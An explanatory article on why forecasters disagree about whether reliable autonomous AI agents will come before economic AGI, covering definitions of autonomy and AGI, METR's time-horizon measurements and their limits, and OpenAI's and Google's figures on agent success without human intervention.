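# Why forecasters disagree about whether reliable autonomous AI agents will arrive before economic AGI

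## What reliable autonomy and economic AGI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely refers to AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Forecasts of its arrival often conflate two milestones. The first is an AI agent that works reliably for long stretches without human intervention. The second, economic AGI, is AI that can do most paid work at a quality and cost that compete with people. Some forecasters expect reliable agents first. Others expect economic AGI first, and still others think it cannot arrive until agents are reliable. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words for different things.

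A system's autonomy is separate from its economic value. A tractor multiplies a farm's output but does nothing without a farmer. An AI agent that spends a week alone sorting and re-sorting files that nobody needs is autonomous but produces nothing of value. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a less extreme case, an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs unsupervised in the background of another program, doing large numbers of calculations. This agent can do very little, yet it has more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

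### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take a series of actions toward a goal that someone has given it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven earlier definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and found that all of them included autonomy. In their view, agents are distinctive because they plan and carry out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance.

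Autonomy means carrying a goal through to the end without human intervention, which here means a person correcting or redirecting the agent while it works. The term can refer to what an agent may do or to what it can do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy on this scale if its developer makes it ask before each action. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) instead treats autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments "without necessary human supervision or ...". This definition allows supervision that isn't necessary, so an agent that a person watches all day still counts as autonomous if it would have done as well alone.

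Forecasts about whether reliable autonomy or economic AGI will arrive first concern agents' ability to work well without human approval. Any company can remove the approval button from its product at any time, but the quality of the work afterwards is uncertain. The range of circumstances in which an agent can work alone also matters. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-level scale, a system with "high" autonomy performs all its tasks alone in certain circumstances and has human oversight in the rest, while a system with "full" autonomy performs them alone in all circumstances. A prediction that agents will soon run software projects unaided is close to the "high" level, so it would be unfair to judge it by the "full" one.

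Reliability is how consistently an agent completes tasks of a given kind and stays within its limits while doing so. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and split reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or getting the same result when the same task comes round again;
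- robustness, or coping when a tool fails or someone rephrases the instructions;
- predictability, which is the agent's ability to recognize when it is likely to fail;
- safety, which they use narrowly for how bad the consequences of a failure are.

Their measure of consistency in outcomes shows why an average success rate is not enough. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could each average five successes on a set of ten tasks. If one always completes the same five and fails the rest, it scores 1, and its owner can hand over the five it completes without checking the results. An agent with an even chance on each task scores 0, and somebody has to check everything it produces, even though its average is the same.

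An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only if the agent completes its work. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. That 1% may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

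The last basic term is the binding constraint, which is the one missing thing that would bring a milestone forward most if it were supplied. Suppose an agent knows enough law to draft a contract but loses track of the client's wishes after an hour. A better memory would help it far more than additional legal knowledge, so memory is the binding constraint. Forecasters name different candidates, including steadiness over long tasks, the ability to learn on the job, and how quickly firms adopt new technology. Much of the disagreement about which milestone will come first is about whether the two share a binding constraint or have different ones.

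### Measuring autonomy by removing the people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, has proposed a way to measure autonomy for a whole sector of the economy. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if people suddenly became unable to do any of its work but the machines stayed in place.

Cotra's thresholds depend on what would happen to a sector if its people or its AI were removed. So far, removing the people would always have reduced output to zero. At the first threshold, adequacy, AI could keep the sector running without people, however badly. At parity, losing the AI would hurt the sector more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output because their involvement only hinders the work. Chess has already reached this point. A human paired with a computer can at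 best draw against a computer alone, and only by deferring to the machine on every move.

The thresholds are easier to compare if a sector's normal output is set at 1, with *P* as its output without people and *A* as its output without AI (or, in older sectors, without machinery). Adequacy is then *P* > 0, parity is *P* > *A*, and supremacy is *P* > 1. For farming, *P* is 0. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines, which puts *A* below 0.1. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. A huge contribution from machines is therefore not evidence of autonomy.

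A sector can pass parity and still depend heavily on people. With *P* at 0.2 and *A* at 0.1, it has passed parity, but losing the people would destroy four fifths of its output. Cotra uses a stricter test for the full automation of AI research and development. Under this test, the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25% (*P* > 0.75). She calls this threshold arbitrary.

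Nobody would hand a research program over to AI that can barely cope, so AI may become adequate without anyone noticing. The test result also depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra discusses the more extreme idea of an AI population that could sustain itself if every human died. She points out that AI might have the skill to maintain power plants and still fail, because people had kept that job and nobody had built the robots. She regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, since she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate as soon as they can. But to those who expect slow adoption, a low *P* might show only that firms had not yet automated.

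The test does distinguish between automating most of the work and operating without people. In Cotra and Lee's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that for many physical tasks a robot could do 99% of the work and someone would still have to be there for the last 1%. Such a sector is almost fully automated when measured by the share of tasks, but it may not even have reached adequacy under Cotra's test, because if that 1% is in the middle of the process, the sector still can't produce anything without people.

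### Definitions of economic AGI

The best-known definition of economic AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission without redefining AGI. Because the Charter requires high autonomy as well as better performance than humans, economic AGI by this definition cannot arrive before high autonomy does. AI that did 90% of the world's paid work with people checking it would not qualify, whatever its effect on wages.

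In practice, a model can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. When the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition, Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence. She gave the example that the model could not manage a profitable vending machine. No single decision in that job is hard. She attributed the failure to agents being worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which made them worse at long, open-ended projects even while they beat experts at one-shot tasks.

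*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most of the work the economy pays for, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. They describe this definition as similar to OpenAI's, but add that it emphasizes measurable task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit or economic transformation". AI that needs a supervisor could therefore meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires autonomy.

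Other definitions differ on whether the AI must work without supervision. A large survey asked AI researchers about "unaided machines" that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as summarized in Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). "Unaided" requires autonomy, as "highly autonomous" does, and "every task" sets a far higher bar than "most". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead sets the threshold at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It caps the cost of running the AI at five times that of equivalent human labor and has no condition about supervision. An overview by METR mentions a definition based on generating $100 billion in profit rather than on tasks, and a company could presumably earn that with closely supervised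 AI.

Some definitions of AGI are not economic. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose measuring this with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. They distinguish this human-level AI from economy-level AI and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. A forecast for this kind of milestone therefore cannot simply be used as a forecast about jobs.

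Economic AGI has to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at competitive quality and cost, whether or not humans supervise it. Otherwise the definition, rather than the evidence, could settle whether reliable autonomy comes first. Supervision still counts toward the cost. Suppose a task takes a professional ten hours. If an AI does it for the price of one of those hours, and verification (checking that finished work is correct and acceptable) takes two more, the firm saves the price of seven hours. If the output is so erratic that checking takes nine hours, the firm saves nothing, and the AI is not competitive on cost. Economic AGI therefore requires some reliability, even under definitions that don't require autonomy. How much it requires depends on how quickly someone can check the work, which varies enormously between jobs.

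### The possible orders

Reliable agents could arrive before economic AGI. They would complete long projects alone in some fields, most obviously software, but still couldn't do most paid work because it requires manual labor or knowledge that nobody has written down. In Planned Obsolescence, for example, Cotra expects AI research to pass all three of her thresholds before AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, power plants and suppliers, passes even the adequacy threshold.

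Economic AGI could also come first, under human supervision. AI would do most of the work, and people would set goals, check results and handle exceptions, much as the farmer does with the tractor. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes how this could happen in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with Cotra. He argues that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some of them, the job shifts towards whatever AI cannot yet do. Output could rise a lot this way without any sector reaching adequacy.

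Reliable autonomy and economic AGI could also arrive together, because unreliability holds back both. An agent that drifts off course is unsafe to leave alone and a poor substitute for an employee whose value lies in seeing things through. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives an argument that supports this possibility in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It holds that even scientists' jobs depend heavily on agency, coordination with colleagues and coherence over long projects, so AI that could replace a researcher entirely could also replace most other workers. Epoch AI concludes that AI will take ordinary jobs before research jobs. Debates about AI timelines often treat the question of which jobs AI takes first and the question of whether people will supervise it as one, but Epoch AI's conclusion answers only the first.

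Finally, the order could differ between sectors, so the question of which comes first may have no single answer for the whole economy. Cotra's thresholds apply to one sector at a time, and different sectors could cross them at different times. Narayanan stresses the consequences of errors. He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a report has no effect until someone acts on it, while a purchase spends money. Unattended agents might become routine where mistakes do little harm, while in other sectors AI does most of the work and a responsible person approves it.

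Agreeing on terms would narrow the dispute but not end it. Sarma and colleagues observe that substantial disagreement remains even when people share a definition, and that experts with much the same background, employer and evidence often still differ widely about timelines and risk.

### Why the order matters

The order in which reliable autonomy and economic AGI arrive affects how much warning the wider economy gets. If supervised AI comes to do most paid work, it has to do so in ordinary workplaces, alongside people who see what it gets right and wrong. Epoch AI expects this change to be "diffuse and salient." It expects waves of automation to displace workers in many industries before AI transforms science or growth, and public opinion to shift well before the largest effects arrive.

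Cotra worries about the opposite case. In her conversation with Narayanan, she describes companies applying AI almost exclusively to building better AI, so that its effects on everyone else are "back-loaded". The transition might take only a few years, which would be too short for a robust policy response, and people outside the companies would feel it suddenly. Narayanan replies that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual, because adoption lags behind capability.

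Reliable agents could arrive before economic AGI without taking people by surprise. If they were on general sale, everybody would know within weeks. The danger Cotra describes arises when the first ones work mainly inside the companies that build them. She therefore suggests examining those companies' internal productivity experiments and usage logs, and checking whether AI systems there have begun to act as team leads, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. Narayanan agreed that such a finding would substantially change his views, and he supports the disclosure that would make it possible.

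## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The best-known evidence on how well agents work alone comes from METR, which measures each agent's time horizon. This is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the 50% horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Some forecasts of autonomous agents extrapolate this trend, so errors in the trend affect the dates they predict.

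### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to tell from four file names which file is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

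METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

The agent then attempts each task about eight times without help, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length and *h* the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is:

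*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵝ

The left-hand side is the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 when the task is as long as the 50% horizon, *h*. The slope, β, determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Once METR has found the best-fitting values of *h* and β, the same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, but people often mistake it for how long the agent can run. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in an afternoon. Running for longer doesn't raise an agent's horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000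 times, because many people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, so its horizons at higher success rates are more relevant to autonomy. They are also much shorter. Suppose each doubling of a task's length divides the agent's odds of success by about 1.82. Going from even odds to 4 to 1, an 80% success rate, then takes 2.3 halvings of the task's length, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Reaching 99 to 1, a 99% success rate, takes almost 7.7 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

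For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Time horizon | Months until this horizon reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8 |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 18 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 28 |

The last column assumes that the slope stays the same and that each horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same trend and still disagree by more than two years about when agents will handle 27-hour tasks, because one requires 99% reliability and the other only 50%.

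The assumed slope is close to METR's measurement for at least one model. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.56 logits per doubling of task length and a 99% horizon roughly 1/280 as long as the 50% one. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 6 minutes. But the slope varies between models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. With that shallower slope, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

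METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it can't measure them with its current tasks. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

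The logistic curve also fits poorly at the extremes. It implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. An 8-minute horizon at 99% therefore illustrates how fast horizons shrink as the required reliability rises, but should not be taken as a measurement.

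A 50% success rate can also come from very consistent behavior. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. In Rabanser and colleagues' terms, these agents are more consistent than their average success rate suggests. That consistency helps an employer only if someone can tell in advance which tasks the agent will complete. The results also don't show whether errors within a single long task occur at random.

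### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people two seconds. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. METR expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

Growth since then has been faster. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure for Opus 4.6, the last in this table:

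| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

Cotra had guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, though. The intervals in the table widen because the best models were passing nearly every task in the suite, leaving few that could be used to measure how much better one model was than another. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that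 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks were the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a new set of longer, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would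 be a doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them does not properly measure growth.

The update also covered work that is harder to score. METR had models score philosophical arguments and design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then assessed. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's account of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but models remain weaker there than at coding. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is easy to apply when a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when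 choosing a new research direction.

### Limits that affect the level of the horizon

If every horizon METR reports were ten times too long, agents would reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings later than METR's measurements imply. That delay is one year if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost two years at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper. An error that inflates all horizons by the same factor therefore has a limited effect on forecasts, and the effect is smaller when growth is faster, but it has a large effect on estimates of what agents can do today.

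The first such limit is that METR's tasks are self-contained and require no background knowledge of a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. When METR had people fix real problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held for the latest models, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take an experienced colleague between one and a half and five and a half hours. This was a small test on one organization's code, but it is unsurprising that maintainers were faster. A time horizon of one working day therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an employee who knows the project does in a day.

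Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were roughly as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor perception. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some areas, the length of a task is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it, so measuring a horizon doesn't work. OpenAI found that freelance software jobs with higher pay, which presumably take longer, were no harder for its models. Because horizons vary so much, one measured almost entirely on software is weak evidence about when economic AGI will arrive.

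The third limit is automatic scoring, which may overlook much of what an employer would care about. To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' automated tests in 38% of its attempts, about the rate expected from its one-hour horizon. METR then judged 15 of its submissions as a whole and found that none could be accepted into a project without substantial further work. The four that had passed the automated tests all included too few tests of their own, and most of the four also had faulty documentation or formatting.

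METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the submissions that had passed, and 42 minutes on average across all 15. An agent that saves a developer most of a 78-minute job is economically useful, at least if its work is quick to review, but it hasn't finished the job alone. This evidence fits the view that AI could become valuable under supervision well before it becomes autonomous. The study's weaknesses include its small sample and its use of a basic agent setup with a model from early 2025. Both projects also have very strict standards, and an agent might do better where full documentation isn't required. The study mainly shows that an agent's success rate on automated tests can be much higher than the share of its work that people could use without changes.

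Statistical choices also change the level of the horizon estimates, though usually by less. Barry tried several reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. He concluded that the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the analysis, since a few tasks can change a model's result considerably.

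The 80% horizon is particularly uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates it about tenfold, whereas most of Barry's alternatives suggested that METR had understated it. Moss reasons that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, and that when the horizon requires a high success rate, the hard tasks shorten it more than the easy ones lengthen it. But Moss finds that the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year, which is consistent with the arithmetic for a tenfold error.

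Human completion times are another source of error. METR treats each task's length as exact, but Barry estimated that a single person's time could easily be too long or too short by a factor of three. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

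### Limits that affect the growth rate

An error in the growth rate matters more for forecasts because it compounds. A 27-hour horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. That would take nine or ten months at the current pace, or a year and a half if horizons doubled every seven months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 22 months at the current pace, or 43 months at the slower one.

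The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR moved from its first task suite to its second, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because GPT-4's horizon came out shorter on the new tasks and GPT-5's longer. The difference was within the margin of error, but it shows that changing the tasks can shorten the estimated doubling time by about 20%, even when the models are the same.

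A bias that grows with task length would also distort the trend. Of the 31 tasks in the second suite that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. If its estimates for the rest were consistently too high, recent models would seem to have improved faster than they had. ErnestScribbler suggests the opposite bias is also possible, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than typical professionals. That would make hard tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and has asked METR for it.

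Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and the spline predicted success on unseen tasks better. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

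Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result weakens the case for projecting that growth onto longer tasks. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond about 30 hours, the longest tasks they studied. If difficulty again barely rises over some range of lengths, horizons could shoot up with little improvement in ability, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

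The measured growth rate also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. METR fixes the success rate at 50% or 80%, but people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes measuring the longest task at which AI is still more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. Comparing AI with human reliability is arguably the right approach for someone deciding whether to replace a worker. But METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, so their failure rate may exaggerate how unreliable a professional would be at work.

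Perhaps the most important doubt is whether time horizons are growing as fast in work that software can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a recent acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence against a growing gap when they rated their tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, all of those tasks were scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening in practice, and that extrapolated 80% horizons are already 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41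 times as long as Google's.

Finally, the trend may not stay exponential. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so there is a good argument that the doubling time must eventually shrink. Kwa points out that there is little data on how sharply it would shrink. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing this one assumption can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. (An Automated Coder is a coding AI whose loss would hurt a leading AI company more than losing all its human software engineers.) It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean, since people usually work with others on projects that take years, and none of the tasks Kwa was describing involve working with a person.

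## How often agents finish real work inside OpenAI and Google

Much of the work inside a company lacks the clear instructions and automatic checks that METR's tasks have. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how agents perform for the people who build their AI. At OpenAI, agents working alone finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, although METR's 50% horizon for the best public models had reached 27 hours. The cause of that gap matters because many forecasters expect reliable autonomy to appear first inside these companies.

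### OpenAI's count of agent labor

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* equates 3.1 of them with 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. The total includes subagents, which other agents launch to handle parts of a task. A failed eight-hour attempt counts as much as a successful one, so the figure measures activity and is only weak evidence of autonomy. By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

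OpenAI's figure for interventions is more useful. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Even if agents had eventually succeeded at every task of this length, they would have done fewer than half of them alone. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the four to eight hours as the time the agents took.

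In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if people had to intervene often. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also allows for human supervision.

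### Success without intervention

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18. It included estimates of how often agents finish delegated tasks without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
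| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate varied even more between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026), TechRadar's account of the report, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. This overstates the failures because the 75% also includes tasks that agents finished with some help.

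The spread matters to anyone deciding what to delegate, because an average across monitoring and serving code would describe neither accurately. A research group could already leave most of its monitoring to agents, but its engineers would still have to stay closely involved in work on the serving code.

### What the classifier can get wrong

According to the September report, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of past work, to group tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. These times were estimates, since OpenAI didn't time people doing the tasks. The classifier then judged whether the agent doing the work had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for November, so the success rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

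Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes a lot of open-ended research, where it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was good. If agents are worse at this kind of work, their success rate across everything researchers delegate is lower than the published rate.

The classifier can also count a success too early. In mathematics, OpenAI released a set of AI-written results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Errors in research code can stay hidden for longer. In METR's study of open-source projects, agents passed the automated tests with work that no maintainer could have accepted without changes, which suggests that this kind of mistake could be common.

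Other errors make agents look less autonomous than they are. If a researcher interrupts an agent out of impatience or because of a new idea, the task no longer counts as one the agent finished alone, even if it could have.

The time estimates are another weakness. Even METR's timings of real people could easily be wrong by a factor of three for a single person, and an AI's guess may be worse. If some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band really take 30 minutes and others take ten hours, the bands overlap, and success will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it does.

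It also matters whose time the classifier estimates. METR's outside contractors needed at least five times as long as the maintainers of the same code. If the classifier estimates the hours a researcher who knows the code would need, a three-hour task at OpenAI might count as 15 hours or more on METR's scale.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

People give agents harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates how long a person would take to do the tasks users give Codex, the company's coding agent. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who had asked for something that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2%. The share asking for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, though from a low base.

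This can hide progress. Suppose researchers used to give agents only the easiest three-hour tasks and now give them harder ones too. Agents could improve at every kind of task while their average success rate stayed flat. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

The average success rate can also rise because researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. Raising monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would lift the average from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This example is extreme. OpenAI reported in September that agents' output on monitoring runs had increased notably since January, but output had also grown in every other category. OpenAI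 warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the doubling from 23% to 46% isn't a clean measure of capability.

### Google's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

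So only about 12% of changes went through without either. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because a code change may be a one-line fix or a week's work, and "steer" could mean anything from rewriting a design to giving a brief hint. The contrast within Google's own data is more informative. AI wrote most of the code, but people were still involved in nearly nine out of ten changes, so AI's share of the code can overstate how much of the programming it has taken over.

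An agent at Google ran unattended for 11 hours without producing finished work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes the run, in which the model looked for ways to speed up a toolkit with nearly 800 source files. The engineers shipped two of its optimizations, which cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40%, and rejected four in review. They had to examine all six to find the two worth shipping. They were also writing for the launch of a new model, so this was presumably one of the better runs.

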